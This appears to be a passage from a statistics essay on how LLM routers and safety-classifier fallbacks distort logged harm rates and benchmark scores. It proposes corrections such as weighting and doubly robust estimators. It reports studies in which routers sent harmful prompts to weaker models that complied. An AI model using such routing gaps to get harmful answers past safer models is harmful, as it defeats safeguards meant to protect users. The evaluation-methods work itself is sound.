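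Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, found routers that sent most harmful requests to the weaker model. They gave 50 plainly harmful prompts to three open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mistral-7B. The routers were trained with RouteLLM, which learns from people's votes between two models' answers. One router sent 4% of the prompts to GPT-4o, another 8% and the third 48%. Mistral-7B complied with every prompt, and GPT-4o with none. The first router therefore let through harmful answers to about 48 prompts that GPT-4o would have refused.

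Of two commercial routers in Amazon's Bedrock service, the one for Anthropic's models sent 10% of the harmful prompts to the stronger model. The one for Meta's models sent 69.3%. (Fifty prompts can't produce 69.3%, so the number of prompts must have differed there.)

The sign of the bias depends on both those percentages and where the router sends the rest of the traffic. The router that sent GPT-4o 4% of harmful prompts also sent it 20% of writing tasks and nearly all coding problems, so for most products harmful prompts would be underrepresented in GPT-4o's traffic. Bedrock's Meta router sent the stronger model 24% of easy coding problems but 75% of writing tasks, so harmful prompts would be overrepresented in that model's traffic in a coding product and slightly underrepresented in a writing product.

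Developers have replaced GPT-4o, Mistral-7B and the Bedrock models many times since these tests, so the refusal rates measured then are of little use for judging current models. How routers distribute harmful prompts is still an open question, and work from late 2026 points to a more complicated pattern than harmful prompts going to the weaker model.

Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, ran two older open routers on public logs of real conversations. With its cut-off set so that half of non-sensitive requests went to the stronger model, RouteLLM sent that model 18.7% of requests flagged as harassment and 29.7% of those flagged for self-harm, but 80.3% of sexual requests and 73.5% of violent ones. Repeated prompts explain part of the harassment result, since the share rose to 35.1% among prompts that had not appeared in an earlier part of the data. The second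 router, notdiamond-0001, sent all four categories to the stronger model less often than other messages of similar length, though the gap for self-harm almost vanished on new prompts.

Message length explains much of RouteLLM's preference for the stronger model on sexual requests. The excess falls from 30 percentage points to 10 when these requests are compared with messages of similar length. Chen makes this adjustment to find out what a routing log reveals about a message's topic beyond what the message's length reveals. The full 30 points still affect the logged harm rate, because the router sent those requests to the stronger model whatever the reason. Chen did not grade any answers, so the results cover only the propensity term of the covariance, not harm.

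A stronger model may not be safer either. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 open-weight models on usefulness and on security, which they define as refusing harmful requests and resisting malicious instructions. Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first in security but ninth in usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth in security but fourth in usefulness. A router that always sent harmful requests to the more capable model could therefore be choosing the less safe one.

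They also scored eight versions of existing routers on security queries from unfamiliar sources, on a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is the best possible choice for every query. Six scored between −15.4 and 1.2, and the other two, both versions of a router called RADAR, scored 15.8 and 19.9. The group's own router, which predicts usefulness and security separately, scored between 46 and 50. A negative score means that a router's choices were less secure than random ones at a similar cost. It is not the same as a positive sum of covariances, because the random baseline does not match each router's traffic shares.

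Commercial routers may sort by topic more than by difficulty. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on accuracy in 14 settings. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between a question's difficulty and the chosen model's ability never exceeded 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all of a benchmark's questions to a single model. These results weaken the case for assuming that a quality router sorts by risk because dangerous questions are hard. If it does sort by risk, the reason is probably that dangerous questions cluster in certain topics, and an evaluator would have to check the direction of the sorting for each topic.

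### When the traffic or the router changes

Frauen and colleagues list confounding and distribution shift, in which the queries change over time, among the problems with logged data. Both can change a model's logged harm rate while the model stays the same, but they call for different remedies.

Suppose the share of risky queries doubles to 4%, perhaps because a guide to misusing the product spreads online. Or suppose the traffic stays the same, but the company retrains the classifier so that it mistakenly diverts 0.1% of ordinary queries instead of 1%.

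| | D logged | F logged | D full-traffic | F full-traffic | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.120% | 2.61% | 0.298% | 0.129% | 0.190% |
| Twice as many risky queries | 0.141% | 3.17% | 0.496% | 0.208% | 0.280% |
| Fewer ordinary queries diverted | 0.120% | 3.80% | 0.298% | 0.129% | 0.190% |

When risky queries double, every rate rises, including the full-traffic rates. Users receive more harmful answers, although neither model has become worse. Choosing models at random would remove the confounding, so D and F could be compared fairly for that month, but it would not make the result valid for a later month with different queries.

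With the retrained classifier, F's logged harm rate rises by almost half while the system rate barely moves, because the classifier no longer sends F thousands of harmless questions that used to dilute its harmful answers. Anthropic's retraining of Fable 5's biology classifier was a change in this direction. If the fallback model's logged rate jumps after such an update, the router may just be making fewer mistakes.

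The company can help tell these cases apart by giving a fixed set of test queries directly to both models each month. If a model's harm rate on that set is steady while its logged rate rises, the cause is probably the traffic or the router. If both rates rise, the model may have changed.

### Comparing within risk categories

An obvious remedy, as with the kidney-stone data, is to group queries by risk, compare the models within each group, and then average the groups in proportion to their shares of all traffic. In the running example, the logged harm rates are 10% for D and 4% for F among risky queries, and 0.1% and 0.05% among ordinary ones. Weighting the groups by 2% and 98% recovers the exact full-traffic rates of 0.298% for D and 0.129% for F.

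The evaluator still has to sample risky queries deliberately to measure D's harm rate on them with any precision. Only 2,000 of the 972,200 queries D answered were risky, so a random sample of 10,000 of its answers would include about 21 answers to risky queries, of which about two would be harmful.

More fundamentally, the remedy works here only because the router treats all risky queries alike. Real classifiers produce a score, and some risky queries score much higher than others. Suppose half of the 20,000 risky queries are severe and half are mild, and the router's score partly separates the two groups but the analyst's label does not.

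| Kind of risky query | Number | Sent to F | D's harm rate | F's harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10,000 | 98% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Mild | 10,000 | 82% | 1% | 0.4% |

As in the original example, the router sends 90% of risky queries to F, and if each model answered all of them, D would answer 10% harmfully and F 4%. F is safer on both severe and mild queries. But D now keeps only 200 severe queries and 1,800 mild ones, and gives 56 harmful answers, a rate of 2.8%. F receives 9,800 severe and 8,200 mild queries and gives about 778 harmful answers, a rate of 4.3%.

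An analyst who compares the models within the "risky" category would therefore conclude that F is more dangerous on risky queries, when it is in fact much safer on them. Averaging over the two broad categories gives full-traffic estimates of 0.154% for D and 0.135% for F. These estimates are closer to the true rates than the raw logged rates are, and they rank the models correctly. But D's estimate is only about half its true value, so the estimated gap between the models is less than half the true gap.

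The covariance formula also applies within a category when each average covers only that category's queries. Grouping queries by category therefore removes the bias only if the router's choices within each category are unrelated to the chance of harm. Categories coarser than the router's score can still meet this condition if the extra detail in the score doesn't predict harm. That is unlikely for a safety router, whose score is designed to predict something close to harm.

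The remaining bias can also make D look too harmful. The router built by Zhang and colleagues uses a small classifier to recognise security queries. The classifier identified 99.6% of those from familiar sources but 74.2% of those from unfamiliar ones. If the queries that a safety classifier misses are mostly mild, D will look too safe within the risky category, as in the example. If they are mostly disguised attacks, D may receive the queries it is most likely to fail on, and will then look too harmful.

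Broad labels can completely hide a router's sorting of queries. In Chen's figures, RouteLLM sent the stronger model less than a fifth of harassment requests and four fifths of sexual ones. For harassment, self-harm, sexual and violent requests combined, counting a request once for each category it falls into, the share was about 53%, almost the same as the 50% for other requests. An analyst with a single "sensitive" label might therefore conclude that sensitivity doesn't affect RouteLLM's routing.

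Labels also contain errors. To protect users' privacy, Chen tried to make a router use each model equally often for medical and other requests of similar length. This almost completely removed the difference in routing when the adjustment used the same labels as the measurement, but about half of the difference remained when it used labels from a cheap classifier. Similarly, when an analyst adjusts a harm rate with unreliable risk labels, mislabelled queries leave some of the confounding in place.

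Adjusting for the text of the query instead of a handful of categories helps if the analyst's method keeps the details that the router used. *Causal LLM Routing* typically represents a query as an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the text, so its adjustment can account only for details that the embedding keeps. Small details of wording can change a router's choice. When Kassem and colleagues added mathematical or coding keywords to queries that had gone to the weaker model, on average 98% of those queries moved to the stronger one. If a summary of the text loses such keywords, and they also affect how a model responds to a harmful request, two queries that look identical to the analyst are not comparable.

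The best variable for grouping queries is the router's own score, or the propensities computed from it, which an analyst can also use to reweight the logged answers. But if the router follows a fixed cut-off, all queries with the same score go to the same model, so a sufficiently fine grouping leaves each group with answers from only one model.

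## Scoring a model only on the queries it was allowed to answer

A fixed set of test prompts removes differences in traffic between models, but only if each model answers every prompt. Outside testers often can't arrange that. They reach Claude Fable 5 through its classifiers, which decline or divert some of the prompts, so they have to decide how to score the ones it didn't answer.

Dropping the prompts that a filter diverted makes the score an average over only the prompts that reached the model. If the filter targets the prompts the model handles worst, the remaining test is easier than the original.

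The severe and mild prompts from the last section show how much the scoring rule matters. Suppose we have 1,000 of each. The router sends 98% of the severe prompts and 82% of the mild ones to the fallback, F, so the default, D, answers 20 severe prompts and 180 mild ones.

| Scoring rule | Harmful answers | Prompts counted | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop diverted prompts | 5.6 | 200 | 2.8% |
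| Block diverted prompts and count them as harmless | 5.6 | 2,000 | 0.28% |
| Let F answer diverted prompts | 83.4 | 2,000 | 4.2% |
| Run D on every prompt | 200 | 2,000 | 10% |

If another company sold an identical copy of D without a router, the copy would score 10%. A league table listing D at 2.8% and the copy at 10% would make D look more than three times as safe, even though they are the same model.

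The best public evidence comes from tests of ability. Blocking queries lowers scores on these tests, where a refusal usually counts as a failure, and improves scores on tests of harm, where a refusal usually counts as a success. The arithmetic of missing answers is the same for both kinds of test.

### The independent tests of June 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before release and let Opus 4.8 answer whatever the classifiers flagged. The two models together scored 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. The system fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it did so on 9% of questions, and Fable 5 scored 53%, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8.

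Blending understates Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on the questions Fable 5 answered. On the diverted questions Opus 4.8 is in effect competing with itself, so they should add almost nothing to the gap. If d is the diverted share, then

blended gap = (1 − d) × gap on served questions

With d at 9%, a blended gap of seven points implies a gap of about 7.7 points on the questions Fable 5 answered. This correction is small, and it does not show how the underlying model would have done on the other 9%.

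The choice of how to score refusals matters far more when the filter removes a large part of a test. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports frequent refusals on biology and cybersecurity, and gives scores with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also reports scores that count every refusal as a failure. Under that rule, Fable 5's score on the company's overall index barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th.

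If both GPQA scores come from the same answers, they narrow down what happened. Only Opus 4.8's correct answers change from right to wrong between the two scorings, so those answers make up 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62% of the test. The filter must have diverted at least that share. Fable 5's own correct answers make up 55.56% of the test, so the filter can't have diverted more than 44.44%. With d in percent, Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was

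55.56 / (100 − d)

The model's accuracy on the questions it was allowed to answer is 89.1% if d, the share of questions diverted to Opus 4.8, is 37.62%, and 100% if d is 44.44%. Over the same range, Opus 4.8's accuracy on the diverted questions falls from 100% to 84.7%. If the two models were equally accurate on the questions each answered, d would be about 40%.

A tester who dropped the refused questions would therefore have reported a score of at least 89%. Another tester, using the same answers, scored the model at 55.56% and ranked it 94th. Neither figure is the underlying model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, because roughly two in five questions went unanswered.

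If a model falls back on every query, it leaves no answers of its own to score. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5 on the coding test ProgramBench. Some tests were never run. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have retained the questions for 30 days.

### Harder tasks or a weaker model

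In September 2026, Vals AI published counts as well as scores for the next version, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. The first four rows below come from its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and the last two follow from them.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 267 | 262 |
| Tasks with fallback | 23 (9%) | 195 (74%) |
| Blended score | 85.02% | 22.90% |
| Score with fallback tasks counted as failures | 79.03% | 10.69% |
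| Score on tasks without fallback | 86.5% (211 of 244) | 41.8% (28 of 67) |
| Score on tasks with fallback | 69.6% (16 of 23) | 16.4% (32 of 195) |

Dropping the fallback tasks would add only a point and a half to the blended score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but would nearly double the score on SRE Bench.

The drop from 41.8% to 16.4% on SRE Bench has at least two possible causes. The diverted tasks may be harder for any model, or the Opus models may be worse at them, perhaps because they had to take over a job halfway through. These counts can't separate the two causes, because the diverted tasks were also finished by different models. If another model attempted all 262 tasks without a filter and also did much worse on the 195 diverted tasks, those tasks are probably harder.

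Such a check is possible for *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tested agents on long professional tasks, such as turning a company's financial filing into structured data, and graded nearly all of them with fixed scripts. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall.

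Those three figures imply a diverted share of about 15%, since 22.8 × 0.85 + 17.6 × 0.15 = 22.0. But the same article says Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which would put the overall rate at 21.0%. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The results of Sun and colleagues suggest an explanation. Their public set had 152 distinct tasks. If each task counts simply as passed or failed, only one split of the 152 produces both percentages: 23 passes among 101 untouched tasks and 9 among 51 diverted ones. This split gives a diverted share of 34%, close to the reported figure, and an overall pass rate of 21.1%. The published overall rate of 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 passes, and half a pass can only be an average over repeated runs, which the group carried out for some of its agents. The overall rate therefore probably averages several runs, while the split between untouched and diverted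 tasks uses one. This explanation is inferred from rounded figures, but it fits all of them, whereas a true diverted share of 15% does not.

GPT-5.5, which Fable 5's classifiers can't affect, passed 23.8% of the untouched tasks and 24.0% of all tasks, so it passed about 24% of the diverted ones. Opus 4.8, working alone, passed 15.8% of both the untouched tasks and all tasks. Neither model did worse on the diverted tasks, so Fable 5's lower pass rate on them is more likely to come from the change of model than from harder tasks. This is consistent with Anthropic's description of Fable 5 as scoring like Opus 4.8 wherever the classifiers trigger. The drop could also be chance, because the difference is five points and its standard error, with 101 and 51 tasks, is about seven.

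So a filter doesn't always leave an easier test. Here it seems to have removed tasks of average difficulty, because it flagged biology and cybersecurity rather than tasks that agents fail. A harm test is different, because the prompts a safety classifier flags are the ones most likely to draw a harmful answer.

Agents have improved much since then. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a revised set of 122 public tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9% and Opus 5.5 has 43.4%. The June results still show how a filter affects a score.

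### Tasks that the filter stops only sometimes

When a test consists of single questions, the classifier can usually decide from the question alone. In a longer task, it also checks what the model writes and opens along the way, so the same task may finish on one run and trigger a fallback on the next.

Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, reports that 20.9% of the model's Terminal-Bench trials hit a safety refusal and moved to Opus 4.8 partway through. LatchBio found that on most of its biology benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The median such run had already produced about 1,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) and executed four commands. In 40% of these runs, the model had opened a .h5ad file, a common format in single-cell biology.

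Let π be the chance that the filter diverts a given item on one run. The items in a test then fall into three strata:

- **Always served:** π = 0, so the requested model answers on every run.
- **Always diverted:** π = 1, so the requested model never completes the item.
- **Mixed:** π lies between 0 and 1, so the outcome depends on the run.

A single run can't separate mixed items from the rest, and a few runs may not be enough either. An item with π = 0.3 gets through three runs in a row about a third of the time.

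Mixed items bias the score because the runs that finish aren't a random sample. Suppose a model would solve a task in half its runs, and that solving it requires opening a file the classifier often flags. If the filter stops 80% of the runs that would have succeeded and 20% of the others, only 20% of the finished runs are successes. If the filter instead mostly stops runs that have gone wrong, the figure could be 80%. Comparing models on identical prompts doesn't remove this bias, because it arises during the run. Cascades have the same problem.

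Selection bias could be severe in a harm test. A classifier that interrupts a reply when dangerous text appears removes mainly harmful replies. In most of the remaining replies, the model refused on its own or gave a harmless answer, so scoring only those would make the model seem to almost never comply with harmful requests.

Software settings also change which runs count. In UK AISI's Inspect, a refused task normally gets a score of zero, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". One of its built-in agents retries a refused step up to three times by default, while another doesn't retry. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of refusal, the first agent gets past that step 94% of the time and the second 50%. Two testers running the same model on the same tasks could therefore end up with different served sets.

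Inspect's logs let a tester separate the served tasks from the diverted ones. But Anthropic's API gives the category of a refusal only if the request ends in one. To sort the diverted tasks into biology, cybersecurity and so on, the tester has to run them again with fallback switched off.

The strata also change when the company changes the filter. Mercor tested Fable 5 again after Anthropic re-released it with added safeguards. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the model's score fell by more than ten points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from debugging with the kind of monitoring data live systems produce, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. On APEX-Agents, the score fell only from 43.6% to 43.3%.

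### Which comparisons are fair

| Comparison | Fair? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every model on the always-served items | Yes, for those items | The questions are the same, and each model writes its own answers |
| Every product on all items, with one rule for refusals | Yes, as products | The score reflects what users of each product receive |
| One model's served-only score against another's full score | No | The questions differ |
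| The default model on served items against the fallback on diverted ones | No | The questions and the models both differ |
| The product against the fallback model alone, on diverted items | Yes, for the switch | It shows whether taking over partway costs anything |

The first comparison is the best way for an outsider to judge the models themselves. The tester has to remove mixed items for every model, not just the one behind the filter. If several models have filters, the tester can keep only the items that every model answers itself. If the split worked out above is right, GPT-5.5 passed 24 of the untouched tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* and Fable 5 passed 23. That contradicts the claim in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* that Fable 5 ranks highest on the questions it answered itself, though a difference of one task is too small to rank either model first.

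A test restricted to always-served items excludes the topics for which the company built the filter, so a good result is weak evidence of safety on weapons or hacking. Comparing scores also can't show whether a model has improved between versions if each version is tested on its own served set. A later classifier may let through harder items, and the newer model's score could then fall even though it handles every item at least as well as the older one.

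Both published scoring methods are defensible for judging products. The blended score reflects the performance someone gets in Claude's apps with automatic switching on. The score that counts refusals as failures reflects what a developer gets when calling the API without turning on a fallback. These scores are misleading mainly when readers take the blended score as a measure of the underlying model's ability, or assume that every point lost under the other method shows a lack of ability.

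### Test sets built from past failures

Selection can also happen before anyone runs the test. OpenAI says it built its production benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. A newer model can do better on such a set without being safer overall.

Part of the advantage is regression to the mean. Because answers vary between runs, some of the recorded failures were bad luck. Suppose an old model, A, fails half the time on 1,000 hard prompts and 2% of the time on 9,000 easy ones. A company runs model A once on every prompt and keeps the 680 it fails: 500 hard and 180 easy. If the company runs model A on those 680 again, it will fail only about 254, or 37%. A new model compared with the original 100% would therefore appear much better even if it were an exact copy of model A.

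Re-running A on the finished set removes that error but leaves another. The prompts still concentrate on A's weak points, and a new model, B, has different ones. If r(A) and r(B) are the two models' chances of failing a prompt, B's expected failure rate on the set is

E[r(A) · r(B)] / E[r(A)] = E[r(B)] + Cov(r(A), r(B)) / E[r(A)]

This is the formula for a logged rate from the previous section, with A's failures in place of the router's choices. When A is re-run, the covariance becomes the variance of r(A). No other model with the same average and spread of failure chances can have a larger covariance, so none can score worse than A.

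Suppose B also fails half the time on 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts and 2% of the time on the rest, but shares only 400 of its hard prompts with A. Both models fail 6.8% of the full collection, but on the selected set, B fails 17% and A fails 37%. A model that inherits most of A's weaknesses would gain less from this selection than B does, and a rival company's model might gain more. The gap widens further if the company trains B on similar cases, which may fix those cases without improving much else.

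Still, hard prompts are worth using because they make it much less expensive to detect a difference in safety between models. Suppose two models have harm rates of 0.3% and 0.2% on ordinary traffic. An evaluator would need to grade about 39,000 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates on a hard set are 30% and 20%, about 290 answers from each are enough.

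A hard set overstates failure rates, but it may still show where a model is strong or weak. *Agents' Last Exam*, which tests ability, offers some evidence. Its public set includes all 38 tasks from the hardest tier, on which most agents pass nothing. Sun and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 had a higher pass rate on the full collection than on the public tasks, but did well in mostly the same fields, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that a hard set can show one model's relative strengths, but it doesn't establish that such a set ranks different models correctly.

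To test on hard prompts without choosing them by one model's failures, an evaluator can collect prompts that either A or B failed, then run both models again on the whole set. In the example above, the two models would then have the same expected score, as they should. If B doesn't exist yet, the evaluator can choose prompts by features that no model's answers influenced, such as the topic or the kind of harm requested, and add B's failures once B is ready to test.

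## Reweighting logged outcomes by the chance of each route

A test set only approximates live traffic. The log records the actual traffic, but each model answered an unrepresentative share of it. An analyst who knows how likely the router was to send each query to each model can use those probabilities to correct for the imbalance.

In the running example, the router sends F 1% of ordinary queries, effectively at random. Each ordinary query that F answers stands for 100 ordinary queries in the whole traffic, so the analyst counts its outcome 100 times. The router sends F 90% of risky queries, so the analyst counts each of those outcomes about 1.11 times.

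Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, because each weight is one divided by the propensity. The method goes back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. It estimates model m's full-traffic rate as

(1/n) · Σᵢ 1{Mᵢ = m} · Yᵢ / p(m|Xᵢ)

where n counts every query in the log, including those that other models answered.

The weights remove the covariance term that distorted the logged rate. Among queries with the same X, a share p(m|X) reaches m, and m answers a share r(m,X) of those harmfully, so without weights they would contribute p(m|X) · r(m,X) to the average. Dividing by p(m|X) leaves r(m,X), and averaging that over all traffic gives the full-traffic rate.

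| Kind of query | F's expected harmful answers | Chance of reaching F | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.9 | 1% | 100 | 490 |
| Risky | 720 | 90% | 1.11 | 800 |
| Total | 724.9 | | | 1,290 |

The total of 1,290 per million queries, or 0.129%, is F's true figure. The same calculation for D gives 970.2/0.99 + 200/0.10 = 2,980 per million, which is also D's true figure.

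Weights can also be used to estimate how a different router would perform, which is called off-policy evaluation. If the new router sends query X to model m with probability q(m|X), each logged outcome gets the weight q/p. Suppose the company wants to send F 95% of risky queries instead of 90%. F's harmful answers to risky queries then count 0.95/0.90 = 1.06 times each, D's count 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 times, and everything else counts once. The estimate is 1,835 harmful answers a month, down from 1,895, and the drop of 60 has a standard error of only about 7. This assumes that the extra queries sent to F are chosen at random from the risky ones, which would not be true if the company diverted them by lowering the router's cut-off.

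### The price of large weights

The estimate of F's full-traffic rate is much less precise. The 4.9 harmful answers to ordinary queries are an expected number. The actual count would vary from month to month, and each one adds 100 to the estimate. In roughly one month in eight, the count would be two or lower and the estimate around 1,000 or less, and about as often the count would be eight or higher and the estimate around 1,600 or more.

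For rare outcomes, the variance of a weighted count is close to the expected number of harmful answers times their squared weight. For F that is 4.9 × 100² + 720 × 1.11², or about 49,900, so the standard error is 223. About 98% of the variance comes from the 4.9 expected cases with a weight of 100, so grading F's answers to risky queries more carefully would hardly reduce it. Four months of logs would halve the error if the traffic and router stayed the same.

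D's standard error is 145, so the estimated gap between the two models is 1,690 with a standard error of 266. That is enough to show which model is safer, but not to measure the difference precisely.

Analysts often summarise the loss of precision from unequal weights with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each answer's weight. If all weights are equal, it is the number of answers. The effective sample size is about 10,200 for F's 27,800 answers and about 840,000 for D's 972,200.

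The formula uses only the weights, so it can mislead when harm is concentrated in a few queries. D's effective sample size is 840,000 answers, and a plain random sample of that size would have a standard error of 59 per million. D's actual standard error is 145 per million because its largest weights fall on risky queries, where it does most of its harm. F has the opposite pattern, so its actual standard error is 223 per million, lower than the 355 implied by its effective sample size.

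Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found a more serious failure when they used logged responses to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, to rank five ways of generating answers. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the weighted estimates still put only 47% of pairs in the right order, no better than guessing. The weights depended on how likely one model was to write another model's entire response, and the logs contained few responses typical of the model under evaluation. A router picks from a handful of models, which is closer to the small, fixed sets of choices where Landesberg and Narayan think weighting may still work.

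Self-normalised weighting, one of two common adjustments to the weights, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This makes the estimated shares of harmful and harmless answers add up to 100%, which plain weighting doesn't guarantee. With plain weights, the estimated share of F's answers that are harmless would be 99.87%, with a standard error of nearly one percentage point, and the estimate could exceed 100%. Self-normalising removes that problem, but it leaves the standard error of the harm rate at about 223 per million, because almost all of that error comes from chance variation in a few harmful answers.

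Clipping caps every weight at some maximum. With a cap of 20, F's harmful answers to ordinary queries count as 98 instead of 490, and the estimate falls to 898 on average, which is 392 too low. The standard error shrinks to 53, but the typical total error is larger than the original 223. The best cap in this example is about 83, and it reduces the typical total error only to 204. An analyst would need to know the true harm rates to find that cap.

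Clipping plain weights can only lower a harm rate, so it makes models look safer. If the weights are also self-normalised, clipping pulls the estimate back towards the logged rate instead. With the same cap of 20, F's self-normalised estimate is 0.416%, more than three times its true rate. D has no weight above 10, so its estimate stays at 0.298%. F again looks more harmful than D, which is the mistake weighting was supposed to fix.

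### Predicting the outcomes that the log lacks

An analyst can use F's answers to predict how F would have answered the other queries, instead of weighting those answers. An outcome model r̂(m,X) estimates the chance that m answers X harmfully, and the average of r̂(F,X) over all n queries estimates the full-traffic rate. Off-policy evaluation researchers call this the direct method.

Fitting separate rates for ordinary and risky queries is the same as the earlier comparison within risk categories. It gives 1,290, with about the same standard error as weighting, because it still depends on 4.9 expected cases. A more precise estimate requires a model that also uses information from elsewhere.

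Suppose the analyst assumes that F is safer than D by the same factor on every kind of query. F's rate on risky queries is 0.4 times D's, so the analyst multiplies D's 0.1% rate on ordinary queries by 0.4 and predicts 0.04% for F. F's true rate there is 0.05%. The estimate is 392 + 800 = 1,192, which is 98 too low, but its standard error is only about 52 because D's ordinary traffic contains about 970 harmful answers. The typical total error is about 111, half that of weighting. However, the analyst can't tell from F's few harmful answers whether the assumption is slightly wrong, as here, or badly wrong.

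### Combining weights and predictions

The doubly robust estimator begins with the outcome model and uses weighted answers to correct its mistakes. With p̂ for the estimated propensity, it is

(1/n) · Σᵢ [ r̂(m,Xᵢ) + 1{Mᵢ = m} · (Yᵢ − r̂(m,Xᵢ)) / p̂(m|Xᵢ) ]

Every query contributes a predicted outcome for m. Queries that m answered also contribute the actual outcome minus the prediction, given extra weight to represent similar queries that went elsewhere.

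For queries with the same X, the average of the bracket is r̂ + (p/p̂)(r − r̂). Subtracting the true rate r leaves the error:

(r̂ − r) · (1 − p/p̂)

The first factor is zero if the outcome model is right, and the second is zero if the propensities are right. So only one of them needs to be right for the estimate to approach the true rate as the log grows, which statisticians call consistency. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) derived this product of errors for off-policy evaluation in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, building on older work in survey statistics and medicine.

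The table shows F's expected estimate under different mistakes. The wrong propensity for ordinary queries is 2% instead of 1%, and the wrong outcome model predicts 0.04%. The true figure is 1,290.

| Method | Right propensities | Wrong propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 1,290 | 1,045 |
| Wrong outcome model alone | 1,192 | 1,192 |
| Doubly robust, wrong outcome model | 1,290 | 1,241 |
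| Doubly robust, right outcome model | 1,290 | 1,290 |

Here the doubly robust estimate is closer to the truth than either method alone, even though both models are wrong, but this isn't guaranteed. If the analyst put the propensity at 0.25%, each error of the outcome model would count 400 times, and the doubly robust estimate would be 1,584, which is further from the truth than the outcome model's own estimate.

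Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public classification data sets. They revealed the result of one randomly chosen label per example and estimated a classifier's error rate from those results alone. The outcome model's estimates were off by between 0.063 and 0.281 on average, while those from weighting and the doubly robust estimator were off by at most 0.007. In total error, which also counts random scatter, the doubly robust estimator matched or beat weighting on eight of the nine sets. The outcome model alone beat weighting on the two smallest sets because its estimates varied less, which made up for their bias. In a second experiment, on visits to an internet portal, the doubly robust estimator's total error was on average 13.6% lower than that of weighting.

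Gains like these in precision largely disappear when the outcome is rare. Dudík and colleagues split the estimator's variance into parts, and an outcome model can shrink only the part that comes from differences in expected outcome. It can't shrink the part that comes from chance in whether a given answer is harmful. For F's ordinary queries, that part is about 2,000 times as large as the one the model can shrink, so the doubly robust estimate of F's harm rate still has a standard error of about 223. The estimator protects a safety evaluator against bias, but it adds little precision unless the outcome model can predict which ordinary queries F would answer harmfully.

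The correction can also add noise. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, estimated the quality of 20 models' news summaries from a simulated log of 20,000 ratings and randomised experiments of 100 to 800. The doubly robust correction reduced the error from 0.048 to 0.039 for an outcome model fitted to the biased log, but raised it from 0.084 to 0.161 for one fitted only to the small experiment. The experiment selected each of the 20 models with equal probability, so the method multiplied every correction by 20.

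### Where the propensities come from

A company whose router picks models at random can log the exact probability of each route. Anyone else has to estimate these probabilities, usually by training a classifier to predict from X which model answered.

Estimates of each route's probability have to use the content of the query, not just convenient features such as its length. On new prompts, Chen found that RouteLLM sent harassment and self-harm requests to the stronger model 19 percentage points less often than other messages of similar length. For medical requests the gap was 31 points, though their labels were unreliable. Estimates based on length alone would be wrong by about these amounts for these topics.

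Errors in the propensities hurt some methods far more than others. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark on allocating a limited number of treatments, replaced exact propensities with estimated ones. The error of plain weighting grew several-fold, while that of the doubly robust estimator hardly changed. With exact propensities, a low effective sample size was a good warning that an estimate was unreliable. As the estimated propensities got worse, this relationship weakened and eventually reversed.

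In large products, it may not be clear which probability to estimate. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's advertising system, where auctions, filters and business rules all act after a model ranks the ads. Nobody logs a propensity for the final choice, and one is hard to define. A routed chat product can have similar layers, such as a classifier, a usage limit, a carry-over from an earlier turn and a check on whether the fallback is busy. The relevant propensity is the chance that m's answer reaches the user after all these layers have acted.

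An estimated propensity of 90% may also mean either that the router sends 90% of such queries to F at random, or that it follows a fixed rule based on details the analyst lacks, and 90% of the queries met the rule's condition for F. In the second case, if those details also predict harm, the weights are wrong even though the classifier predicts the routes as well as the recorded data allow.

### Causes missing from the log

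All these methods rest on three assumptions besides accurate models. The route of one query must not change the outcome of another. Every kind of query must have some chance of reaching each model, since a propensity of zero can't be inverted. And X must include everything that affects both the route and the chance of harm, an assumption *Causal LLM Routing* calls ignorability.

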